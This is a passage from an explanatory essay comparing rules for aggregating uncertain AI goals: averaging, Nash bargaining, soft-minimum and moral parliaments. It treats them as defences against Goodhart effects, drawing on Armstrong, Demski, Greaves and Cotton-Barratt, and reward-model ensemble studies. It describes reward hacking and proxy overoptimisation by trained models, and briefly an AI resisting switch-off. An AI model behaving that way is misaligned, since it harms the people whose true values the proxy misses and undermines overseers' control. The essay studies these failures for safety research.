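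Some of Riedener's options have results that depend on which theory is true, such as a button that makes an animal suffer only if a certain theory is correct. Asking a reliable human which reading is right is an option of this type. After asking, the AI spends everything on humans if R1 is right and everything on videos if R2 is right. The plan scores 1 under whichever reading is right, so its average is 1, compared with 0.9 for spending on videos without asking. The delegates in the moral parliament opposed asking because each side counted the chance that the answer would go against it. That objection disappears if the AI scores the plan under each candidate on the assumption that the candidate is right. An agent that uses Nash bargaining could score plans this way too, so this advantage isn't unique to the average.

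### Independence and the coin toss

An agent that uses Nash bargaining escapes Harsanyi's conclusion by giving up Independence, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if one gamble is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third result into both doesn't change which is better. So if two options are equally good, a lottery between them is as good as either.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that Nash bargaining violates Independence. In the budget example, spending everything on humans and spending everything on videos both have a product of 0, so the rule ranks them equally. The lottery with a 10% chance of the first and a 90% chance of the second has a product of 0.72, so the rule ranks it above both of its possible outcomes.

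Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself, because any rule that truly differs from the average has to break one of the axioms. But suppose the AI draws lots and videos win. If it then reconsiders, spending everything on videos has a product of 0, whereas destroying a tenth of the budget and drawing again has a product of 0.65. The same comparison holds after every draw, so the AI could keep drawing until very little money was left. It could avoid this by treating the first draw as binding, but then it would have to carry out a plan that its own rule now ranks below drawing again.

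People sometimes have a good reason to prefer a lottery. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi that when only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin for it may be better than giving it to one of them, because both get a fair chance. That reason is hard to apply to two guesses about a single goal.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object more strongly to the coin toss itself, which they doubt donors would like as much as splitting the money. They think the average handles such cases better. If each cause has diminishing returns, maximising the average can lead the donor to split the money. If returns are constant, splitting may be a mistake, however natural it feels. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who think a donor should divide money in proportion to credence, would not accept this second answer.

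### Demski's reply

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that an AI's probabilities can be good enough for the average to be safe. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski's reply to Armstrong, starts from the premise that a roughly right goal is dangerous to optimise. A weighted mixture of such goals is also only roughly right. It might withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski sees no reason why it should never fail. An option that is terrible under one candidate can still have the highest average if it is moderately better under many others.

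In a first analysis, Demski finds that the right candidate is guaranteed some consideration only if the agent's credence in it is above one half. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the agent's credence in the right candidate is *p*, and some option scores 1 under that candidate. That option's average score is at least *p*. An option that scores 0 under the right candidate and 1 under all the others averages 1 − *p*, so it can win if *p* is less than one half. When *p* is above one half, the chosen option must score at least (2*p* − 1)/*p* under the right candidate. This minimum is one third when *p* is 0.6 and about 0.89 when *p* is 0.9.

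Armstrong answered in the comments that this worst case assumes the right candidate's score is roughly linear in resources. If losing some key feature would sharply lower the score, as with −L in the budget example, an averaging agent would usually avoid the loss. Demski agreed that further assumptions were necessary and suggested that candidates learned from the same data would tend to agree, making it hard to ruin one while satisfying the rest, but didn't think this was quite enough. It helps little in the happy-humans case, where a universe full of footage is perfect under one reading and worthless under the other.

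Another comment describes an AI with a credence of one half in each of two goals, making paperclips and making staples. The AI could design an object that works as both, but averaging favors this compromise only when it is efficient. If the object takes more than twice as much material as a plain clip or staple, the average is higher when the AI makes only clips or only staples.

Demski also questions the credences. Maximising the average is the best policy if the right goal was drawn from the agent's probability distribution, or if the distribution exactly captures the designers' uncertainty. Neither is realistic for an AI that is a small part of the world it has to model. Bayesian learning usually needs realizability, the assumption that at least one hypothesis is exactly right, and without it the credences may never settle. Demski would also require calibration, meaning that the agent's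 estimates should not be predictably too high or too low. An agent that has often seen a certain kind of estimate turn out too high can learn to lower it. However, calibration gives little protection against extreme options that the agent has rarely met, which a strong optimiser tends to look for.

Armstrong accepts that realizability is necessary. He hopes to define the right goal as the output of a fixed procedure, so that the list of candidates contains it by construction. Demski leans more toward quantilisation, in which an AI picks at random from, say, the best 1% of ordinary options instead of taking the best one. The more certain the AI is of its goal, the smaller the fraction it can safely use. Demski suspects that a probability distribution over goals, however accurate, can only justify a limited amount of optimisation.

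This is a good argument for limiting how hard an AI optimises, but it doesn't favour the cautious rules over the average. An agent that maximises the soft-minimum or the Nash product also optimises hard, and it relies on the same list of candidates and usually the same credences.

Wei Dai, another commenter, raised the opposite worry about Armstrong's proposal. An AI that stays uncertain forever could waste an astronomical amount on values that people might have had but don't. Armstrong replied that he would accept a known loss to avoid a likely disaster, especially if extra resources matter less and less to people. Although he defends averaging, he also conceded that no Bayesian framework describes well how an AI learns to separate acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones.

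### The missing common scale

Unlike Nash bargaining, the average also needs a common scale. Harsanyi's theorem shows that the agent must use some set of weights, but not which ones. In the budget example, the agent switches from videos to humans once a full budget under R1 counts for more than nine times as much as a full budget under R2, and the training data doesn't determine that ratio.

Harsanyi thought that people who accept his conditions must act as if they could compare utilities, even if no real comparison exists. Philosophers still disagree about whether his theorem assumes such comparisons, implies them or, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think, does neither. Riedener uses his own theorem to explain what the comparisons are. On his account, the claim that more is at stake under one theory than under another is a claim about how a reasonable overall ranking treats the two. This makes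 the comparisons meaningful, but an AI that doesn't yet have an overall ranking can't use the account to find one.

Another approach is to rescale the candidates so that their scores vary by the same amount. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test this with a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals count morally and must choose among four proposals. The table shows each proposal's scores and its average when both theories have equal credence and each theory's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

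| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count | Average without the rat proposal | Average with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat proposal, but including it changes the winner from disease eradication to cash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the variation only among options on the Pareto frontier, which removes the problem here. In the budget example, both readings already run from 0 to 1 along the frontier, so this method leaves the scores unchanged and the AI still spends everything on videos.

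Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat this version of the average as the main rival to Nash bargaining. In 2019 they rated the two about equal at ignoring hopeless options. They found Nash bargaining somewhat less prone to domination by an unlikely theory with enormous stakes and saw this as the best remaining argument for it, though they weren't sure that such domination is always wrong. They still tentatively favored the average, because of the coin toss and because Nash choices depend on how decisions are grouped.

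This verdict is still in the abstract of the Greaves and Cotton-Barratt working paper, issued by the Global Priorities Institute in 2023, but not in the abstract of the article in the 2024 volume of the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*. In the article's abstract, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write that the bargaining model and the rescaled average both behave in many of the ways the bargaining model's supporters hoped, and that it seems "an open question" which is superior.

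## Which rule resists Goodhart effects best

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judged the rules mainly as guides for a person torn between moral theories. An AI that searches a vast range of options is a harder test, because it will tend to find the options that its rule overrates. Armstrong defends the average, but he accepts that maximising it can be dangerous when the right candidate has a low credence, is harder to optimise than the others, has diminishing returns that the agent has left out, or conflicts with the other candidates, so that their gains come at its expense.

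### Four conditions that cause trouble for the average

The budget example can show the effect of the first three conditions. Each column after the first changes one thing about the example, and each number is the share of the budget that goes to humans. The last row assumes that the delegates agree on a split.

| Rule | Original example | Credence in R1 is 0.001 | Happiness costs ten times as much | Both scores have diminishing returns |
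|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Nash bargaining, disagreement score 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Soft-minimum, β = 10 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Parliament | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.19 |

Armstrong thinks low credence in the right candidate is the hardest condition to rule out, because learning tends to favour simple proxies. He would prefer to raise that credence, and considers making the AI fairer between candidates second best. Nash bargaining and the soft-minimum both make it fairer, but as the credence falls, the right candidate's share at first shrinks much less under the soft-minimum.

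The soft-minimum protects humans only if the credence in R1 is high enough. With β = 10, they get nothing once it falls below about one in 22,000. If the learning method halved a candidate's credence for every extra bit needed to describe it, R1 would get no money if its description were 15 bits (about two characters of text) longer than R2's. Nash bargaining would still give it about one part in 33,000 of the money, which is hardly better.

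In the third column of shares, R1 is hard to optimise. A full budget buys only a tenth as much happiness as before, so R1 scores *x*/10. The average would give humans nothing even if the credence in R1 were 0.9, because moving the whole budget to humans would add 0.09 to the average and take away 0.10. Nash bargaining gives the same shares as before, since the change only divides R1's scores by ten. The soft-minimum gives humans more money than before, because R1's scores are now so low. The strict minimum would give humans much more still, 0.91 of the budget, for a score of 0.09 under both candidates.

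An AI that considers many reward functions will put its effort into the few that are easy to optimise and not too unlikely. Armstrong compares this problem to the winner's curse in auctions. His remedy is to rescale the candidates so that all of them are about equally easy to satisfy.

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives a larger example, in which an agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. It knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Up to 99 of the uncertain variables are "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much money to reach the same value. If the agent maximises the expected mean of the variables that people care about, it leaves the stiff ones barely above zero, although people probably care about some of them.

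Armstrong then makes each candidate more cautious by scoring it at the *lowest* of the variables that people care about, and the agent maximises the expected value of these scores. When only a few variables are stiff, the agent bets that none of them matters and mostly ignores them. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that at least one matters is above 98%, and the agent has to look after all 1,005. He finds this much closer to what we would want. A soft-minimum within each candidate would also work, with less extreme caution. This follows his general strategy of putting the caution inside each candidate while still averaging across them.

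Language-model training has produced the same failure with known goals. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a fixed weighted sum can steer training towards rewards that are easier to earn or occur more often, even when every reward is valid. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) looks at rules that treat a hard main reward and an easy secondary reward alike. In one experiment, the true reward was 90% main reward and 10% secondary reward. It rose at first and then fell towards 0.19, although a policy that favoured the main reward would have scored 0.83.

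The proof of that result relies on the combined score rising when the model earns only the easy reward. This is true of the average and the unweighted soft-minimum, but the proof doesn't cover a plain product or the strict minimum, because they stay at zero until the model earns some of both rewards. This counts in favour of the Nash product, though a product that stays at zero also gives a learning system no signal to learn from at the start.

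Suppose the agent ignores diminishing returns, assuming that both scores grow in proportion to the money spent when they really grow with its square root. This mistake has no effect under Nash bargaining and hardly any under the soft-minimum. Under averaging, the agent gives humans nothing when it should give them about 1% of the budget. That share would raise R1's score from 0 to 0.11 and lower R2's by less than 0.01.

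Armstrong uses this to explain why people fear Goodhart effects. He thinks we know that our preferences aren't linear, and that a world with twice as much friendship but no fun would not be as good as one with both. In a variant of his robot example, he makes the *n*th turn on a square worth 1/(log *n* + 1) instead of 1. The robot then keeps returning to both squares forever, as long as neither of its credences is zero.

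If the robot's credences were 0.9 and 0.1, it would spend about 3,000 turns on the first square before a turn on the second was worth more, even ignoring the time it takes to cross. The agent also has to know how quickly returns diminish. If it averages over several possible rates, the scores that level off most slowly will dominate the result when there are a lot of resources to allocate.

Armstrong adds two squares to the robot's world. One gives a reward of 0.7 under the left-hand candidate and 0.5 under the right-hand one, and the other gives the reverse. With credences of 50.1% and 49.9%, the first new square averages about 0.6, so the averaging robot goes there and does reasonably well under both candidates. The soft-minimum and Nash bargaining also prefer the new squares to the extremes, so the choice of rule matters much less when the candidates can gain together.

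He then considers squares that pay 1.5 under one reward and −0.1 under the other. The average now favours punishing the less likely candidate. Suppose the robot has to pick one square and stay there:

- Under the soft-minimum with β = 10, it picks the ordinary left-hand square, which pays 1 and 0.
- Under Nash bargaining with a disagreement score of 0, it may not use either punishing square. But every remaining square pays 0 under at least one reward, so the products are all zero and the rule can't choose between them.
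- In a parliament with plurality voting and no deals, the left-hand delegates have a majority and choose to punish the other side.

If the robot may toss a coin, the soft-minimum has the same weakness as Nash bargaining. Both rules choose a toss between the two punishing squares because its expected score is 0.7 under each candidate, even though either outcome scores below zero under one of them.

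Armstrong expects the worst conflicts between goals that directly oppose each other, such as keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering. Goals that merely compete for money are less of a problem.

### How much loss each rule accepts

A Goodhart effect often starts when a wrong candidate utility function enormously overrates an option. A useful test is therefore to let R2's score for an option grow without limit and see how large a loss under R1 the agent will accept in return.

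We start from an option that scores *s* under both candidates, so that its soft-minimum is also *s*. A new option scores *s* − L under the losing candidate, which has credence *p*. As the other candidate's score grows, the new option's soft-minimum rises towards its upper bound, s − L + (1/β) log(1/p). The agent accepts the new option only if this is at least *s*, so

L ≤ (1/β) log(1/p)

With β = 10 and *p* = 0.1, the agent would give up at most 0.23 of R1's score, however good the new option looks under R2. The limit is tighter if R2's score is already higher than R1's. In the budget example, the soft-minimum's choice scores 0.39 under R1 and 0.61 under R2, and from there the agent would give up at most 0.07 of R1's score.

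The same bound holds for every candidate, so it also gives a guarantee about the agent's final choice. If the agent has a safe option that scores *s* under every candidate, its choice must score at least s − (1/β) log(1/p) under the correct candidate, where *p* is now the credence in that candidate. An even split of the budget scores 0.5 under both candidates, so R1 is guaranteed at least 0.27. This holds even if other candidates contain huge errors, as long as the safe option is still available.

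Nash bargaining trades in ratios. If R2's gain doubles, the product stays the same when R1's gain falls by a factor of *k*, where

2^0.9 = k^0.1

This gives k = 2⁹ = 512. Doubling R2's gain therefore justifies cutting R1's gain to 1/512 of what it was, while doubling R1's gain justifies cutting R2's by only about 7%. R1's gain can get arbitrarily close to zero if R2's score keeps growing, but it never reaches zero, so R1's score always stays above the disagreement point.

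Nash bargaining resists Goodhart effects better when scores have a ceiling. At the Nash solution of the budget example, R2 scores 0.9 and can't go above 1, so its gain can grow by at most a ninth. R1's score could then fall from 0.10 to 0.04 at the lowest. A Nash bargaining agent with unbounded scores has much less protection than one whose scores all run from 0 to 1.

An agent that maximizes the average would accept a loss of up to nine points under R1 for each point gained under R2, with no floor on the R1 score. The table starts from a score of 0.5 under both candidates and shows the largest loss under R1 that an agent would accept.

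| Rule | R2's score rises to 1 | R2's score rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.5 | No limit |
| Nash bargaining, disagreement score 0 | 0.499 | Just under 0.5 |
| Parliament, with a lottery if talks fail | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Soft-minimum, β = 10 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

How well the parliament resists Goodhart effects depends on its protocol. Without deals, R2's 90 delegates win a plurality vote, and R1's loss has no limit. If a lottery decides the outcome when talks fail, R1's delegates will refuse any deal that is worse for them than the lottery, however much R2 would gain. The figure of 0.4 assumes that R2's favourite option scores 0 under R1, which makes the lottery worth 0.1 to R1's delegates. If that option scored −4, the lottery would be worth −3.5 to them, and they would accept deals nearly that bad.

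The soft-minimum does best of the four on this test because it is the only one that limits the loss to a fixed amount. But the limit is in units of score, so it is only as meaningful as the common scale. If R1's scores ran from 0 to 0.1, a guarantee of "at most 0.23 below the safe option" would be useless. The limit also grows as β falls. When β is below about 2.3, the score of a candidate with a credence of 0.1 could fall from 1 to 0.

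### When the right goal is missing from the list

All these guarantees assume that the right candidate is on the list. Armstrong treats a missing candidate as the extreme case of low credence, and says that missing candidates are probably the most important problem to solve in the area.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about many features of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another. The first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every feature missing from its goal ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could still do better by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a feature in its goal. The proofs are in *Avoiding the Midas Touch*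 (2020), a supplement to the same work.

A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart*, another of Armstrong's posts, gives an example in which your true utility is *x* + 2*y*, but you have only noticed that *x* matters. Both draw on the same pool of resources, and *x* + *y* can't exceed 20. At first *x* is 2 and *y* is 10, so your utility is 22. Raising *x* to 10 uses up the spare resources and raises your utility to 30. After that, each unit of *x* you add takes away a unit of *y*, and when *x* reaches 20 your utility is down to 20, which is lower than when you started.

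The same argument applies to a list of candidates. Suppose people also value privacy, which costs money to protect, but neither R1 nor R2 includes it. If the AI spent anything on privacy, it could raise both scores by moving that money to humans and videos. The average, the Nash product, the soft-minimum and the strict minimum all increase when both scores increase, and every delegate in a parliament would support the change. So under all of these rules the AI spends nothing on privacy, and a larger β doesn't help.

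Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which true utility ends below any chosen level. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it infeasible or undesirable, and the features missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth thinks that this condition doesn't capture the problem. It rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can fail for those functions too. The theorem also applies only if the missing features can fall far enough, which they may not. In Neth's example, a person values the sum of two features, happiness and beauty, and the constraint allows at most about 4.25 of one when there is none of the other. An agent that maximises only happiness ends with a total of about 4.25. The person is worse off if they started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but better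 off if they started with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

Neth suggests a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some feature that the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and any feasible world in which that feature fell to its minimum would be worse than today's. If it holds, an agent that keeps maximising the proxy will eventually make things worse than if it had done nothing. The condition seems plausible for features such as privacy, but it doesn't determine how long the damage would take. Neth also considers using several proxies and requiring the agent to do well on all of them. He thinks this helps but doesn't solve the problem, since they can all still miss a feature that nobody can measure.

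One response is to replace a short list of candidate utility functions with a much larger set. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in small simulated environments, and in 19.3% of them the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised a proxy harder. They assume that the true reward lies within some angle of the proxy, where a small angle means that the two rank ways of acting similarly. Their method stops optimising as soon as the next step could lower *any* reward within that angle. This stopping point has the best worst case of any along the optimisation path, so the method amounts to applying a strict minimum to infinitely many candidates.

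Early stopping prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true reward lies outside the angle, the guarantee fails, and the result can be as bad as ordinary optimisation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a similar approach. It optimises for the worst reward function with a given correlation with the proxy, and reports better worst-case performance and more stability than the earlier method ORPO.

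Another response is to model the proxy's error directly. *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows only that the true utility is a proxy V plus an unknown error W. If W is as likely to be positive as negative, the errors cancel in the average, and an averaging agent maximises V. Armstrong then adds the fact that maximising V would be worse than some default policy. This rules out more of the favourable errors than the unfavourable ones, so the agent no longer just maximises V. A commenter replies that the agent may find a quite different policy that also scores highly on V in a bad way and that the new fact doesn't penalise.

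The soft-minimum would be cautious even without the extra fact. If W follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², the variance approximation is exact:

S = V − βσ²/2

An agent using the soft-minimum avoids options where the proxy is very uncertain. This is an advantage over averaging the candidate utility functions, but only if the agent knows where the uncertainty is large. A feature that nobody has thought of doesn't show up as uncertainty.

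A third response is to keep people involved. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* shows that overoptimisation disappears if the robot can hold all the unmentioned features constant, and does less harm if people keep updating its goal to cover what currently matters most. Neth objects that both remedies would require people to measure the features they used a proxy to avoid measuring. He prefers the simpler policy of stopping when things seem to be getting worse, building a better proxy and starting again. This works only if people can tell when things are getting worse and the AI lets them switch it off.

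### Ensembles of reward models

No one appears to have published a direct test of the Nash product against a soft-minimum. The closest experiments use *ensembles*, groups of reward models trained on the same preferences. They compare the mean, the minimum and a mean with a penalty for disagreement. Hahami and colleagues relate this penalized mean to the soft-minimum.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model to stand in for human judgement. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the labels. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They optimised answers with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers (up to 12,500) and the ensemble picks the one with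 the highest score.

In best-of-n sampling, ensembles scored up to about 30% better than single reward models with clean labels and up to about 75% better with noisy ones. The minimum and the penalised mean showed no overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original language model removed the rest with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

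Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five reward models disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5 times when the language model optimised the mean, but only by about 20% with the penalty. Optimising the mean moved the language model towards answers that some reward models overrated, and the penalty kept it away from them.

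*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used preferences from human raters and got a less encouraging result. It also compared two ways of making the members of an ensemble differ. In the one that takes less compute, the members share their pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and differ only in the random seed for the final stage. In the other, each member is pretrained separately.

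| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | A larger reward model | Human raters |
| Members differ in | Final training only | Final training, or pretraining too |
| Mean | Overoptimised with noisy labels | Usually at or near the top |
| Minimum | No overoptimisation in best-of-n | Worse overall, slightly ahead with small models on one task |
| Mean with a penalty | No overoptimisation in best-of-n | Slightly ahead of the mean with small models on one task |

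The diversity of the reward models in an ensemble mattered more than the rule used to combine them. On Reddit posts, summaries optimised against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models were better than the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Differences between the combination rules were generally small.

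Training on preferences fixes only the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers to the same question, so each model's scores for that question can all be shifted by an arbitrary constant. If the constants differ between models, the lowest score in the ensemble is not meaningful. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training penalty that pulls the scores towards zero. The soft-minimum also needs a common zero, while the probability-weighted average would rank the answers to a question the same way whatever the constants were.

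Some errors survived every way of combining the reward models. The share of chatbot answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries roughly doubled in length and copied more from the original. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and dropped specific numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so a cautious rule had no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation pushes answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

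This may explain why the two studies differ on the mean. Random label errors affect each reward model a little differently, so a rule that penalises disagreement can catch the resulting errors. A bias in the preferences, such as raters slightly preferring longer summaries, affects all the models alike, so the rule may miss it.

Later theory supports this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how quickly the average of several reward models converges as one adds models from different training runs. Averaging removes the errors that vary between runs, but the errors that every run makes remain however many models one adds. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that estimating the risk from shared errors takes information from outside the ensemble. It also argues that no combination rule is uniquely correct, since each exposes a different part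 of the error. Using models from different developers may not be enough to avoid shared errors. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites evidence that errors can carry over between judges from different model families.

Voting can also fail when voters tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 language models multiple-choice questions and took a majority vote. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If a parliament's delegates had learned from the same data, the majority could likewise outvote a minority that had the right answer.

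Some newer methods use warning signs other than disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that is unlike the reward model's training data, then picks the best of *n* on the reduced scores. This targets the gap that Eisenstein and colleagues found, since several models can give an answer similar scores even when their training data provides little basis for those scores.

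The right degree of caution still has to be found by trial and error. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a related kind of softening on models that control robots. The system chose at random among the high-scoring actions out of 75, instead of always taking the one with the highest predicted score. Moderate softening raised the rate of safe task completion by 8 to 9 points, from 43.8% without any selection. Too much softening lost most of that gain, and no single setting was best for every measure and type of error. This method softens the choice over actions rather than over candidate utility functions, but its temperature also has to be found by trial and error.

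*Pessimism's Paradox* found that more conservative early training also led to more reward hacking later. It studied reasoning models that train first on fixed data and then on their own new answers. In its model of the effect, the damage grows faster than linearly with the conservatism of the first stage. Coste and colleagues worked only with fixed feedback, and left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep retraining the reward models on new human judgements.

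## How the disagreement point changes the outcome

Nash bargaining did worse than the soft-minimum on the Goodhart test because it guarantees only that each candidate's score stays above its disagreement score. How much this guarantee protects people depends on the disagreement point. The budget example has mostly used a disagreement score of 0 under both readings, but R1 and R2 don't require this.

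### Why the rule needs a starting point

Nash bargaining maximises the product of the candidates' gains, where a candidate's gain is its score minus its score at the disagreement point. Suppose an agent multiplied the raw scores instead, and someone added 1 to all of R1's scores. R1 would still rank every option and gamble the same way, but the product would now be highest at *x* = 0, so humans would lose their tenth of the budget. Subtracting the disagreement score cancels the change, because that score also rises by 1.

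When people bargain, the disagreement point is usually what would actually happen if they failed to agree. Bill and Jack keep their own belongings if they can't agree on a swap. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), group members who fail to agree fall back on their outside options. Machine-learning researchers also have a natural default when they use Nash bargaining to train one network on several tasks. Each task is treated as a bargainer over the next small change to the network, and *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) explains that the disagreement point is zero, meaning no change.

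Two candidate utility functions in one AI have no possessions or outside options to fall back on if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, since bargaining between theories is only a metaphor. They treat the disagreement point as a choice, to be made so that the whole rule gives satisfactory answers. This weakens any argument that the rule must be right because its answers are satisfactory. The choice is also easy to overlook. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, designers have to specify a fallback for each agent but usually leave it implicit.

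### Moving the point in the budget example

The disagreement point affects the outcome in two ways. It rules out any option that scores below it under some candidate, and it gives a stronger position to a candidate that has little to gain from a deal. On the flat frontier, one formula covers both effects. If the disagreement scores are d₁ for R1 and d₂ for R2, the share for humans is

x = d₁ + 0.1(1 − d₁ − d₂)

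Each candidate first gets its disagreement score, and the rest of the budget is then split between the two in proportion to their credences. The table gives a possible explanation for each disagreement point.

| Disagreement point (R1, R2) | What might happen without a bargain | Share for humans |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | The money stays unspent | 0.10 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | The owners take the money back and spend 0.3 on each purpose | 0.34 |
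| (0, 0.5) | A standing order sends half the money to a video studio | 0.05 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | The AI draws lots by credence | 0.10, the only eligible split |
| (0.6, 0.6) | The owners would spend the money better than the AI can | No bargain |

The AI's credences and options are the same in every row, yet the share for humans varies almost sevenfold. The result in the last row is sensible if the AI can hand the money back, because no split it could choose would score 0.6 under both readings. If (0.6, 0.6) is only what someone hoped for, the rule gives no answer.

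Raising R1's disagreement score by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the share for humans, while raising R2's by 0.1 subtracts only 0.01. R2 has nine tenths of the credence, so it gets nine tenths of whatever is left after both disagreement scores are met. When R1's score rises, less is left over, and R2 bears most of the loss.

The formula also covers cases where failing to agree would be worse than leaving the money unspent. If R1's disagreement score falls to about −0.11 while R2's stays at 0, humans get nothing. With R1's score at 0, humans get the whole budget only once R2's falls to −9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a general condition for a theory with very low credence to get its way like this. The disagreement point must be far worse for the more credible theory than any available option, and only slightly worse for the other theory. They call this unsurprising, since the more credible theory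 then has a very weak bargaining position, but add that the explanation won't reassure anyone who dislikes the result.

### Points calculated from the options

Calculating the default from the options themselves avoids having to invent one. The anti-utopia point, for example, is made up of each candidate's lowest score. In the budget example, it matches the scores for leaving the money unspent.

With the random dictator point, there is something to bargain over only on the rounded frontier, where humans get 0.03 of the budget, compared with 0.10 under the anti-utopia point. The share is small because the low credence in R1 both reduces R1's chance of winning the lottery and appears as the exponent on R1's gain.

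The random dictator point isn't always well defined either. Suppose R2 gave its top score to two kinds of video, one made with paid actors who enjoy the work and one made by animation. R1 would score the two kinds differently, but R2's scores wouldn't determine which kind is made when R2 is the dictator, so R1's disagreement score would have no definite value.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use credences only once, to set the share of the money that each theory's representative starts with in their market. The gains from any trade then get equal exponents, so humans keep their tenth on the rounded frontier too. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard the starting shares as property rights, like those that people bring to a real market. Someone who doubts that money should follow credence can reply that this assumes the conclusion, because the rule returns the starting shares whenever no trade is possible.

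The anti-utopia point has a more serious fault, which shows up in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's grant-making case. The all-animals view and the humans-only view again have equal credence. Their scores, in that order, were (10, 10) for cash, (20, 0) for vegan leaflets, (15, 9) for disease eradication and (−50, 0) for the rat research.

Without the rat proposal, the lowest scores are 10 and 0. Cash gains nothing under the first view and leaflets gain nothing under the second, so both have a product of 0. Disease eradication wins with gains of 5 and 9, for a product of 45. Adding the rat proposal, which nobody would fund, moves the anti-utopia point to (−50, 0). Cash now has gains of 60 and 10, for a product of 600, while disease eradication has gains of 65 and 9, for a product of 585, so the grant-maker switches to cash.

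The switch happens because the all-animals view prefers disease eradication to cash by 5 points, which is a large difference when gains are measured from 10 but a small one when they are measured from −50. The rat proposal has no effect unless it scores below −30 under the all-animals view. For scores between −30 and −40, the rule picks a lottery that shifts gradually from disease eradication to cash, and below −40 it picks cash outright.

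Nash's axiom about irrelevant alternatives doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the disagreement point stays fixed when options are added or removed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a weaker condition compelling, namely that adding or removing an option that is worse than another on every view should never change the choice. They satisfy this condition by taking the lowest scores only among options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat proposal. Some other disagreement points also satisfy it.

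| Disagreement point | Choice without the rat proposal | Choice with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia point, all options | Disease eradication | Cash |
| Anti-utopia point, Pareto frontier only | Disease eradication | Disease eradication |
| Random dictator point, (15, 5) | Disease eradication with probability 7/9, otherwise leaflets | The same |
| Making no grant, if both views score it at 0 | Disease eradication | Disease eradication |

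The disagreement point matters less when there is a good compromise. In the flooded mine, blocking neither shaft is the bargaining solution whether the disagreement point is zero, the lowest scores on the Pareto frontier, or a lottery ticket for each theory, which Kaczmarek and colleagues use for indivisible choices. The budget example has no such compromise, so its answer depends heavily on the disagreement point.

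### When an AI can invent options

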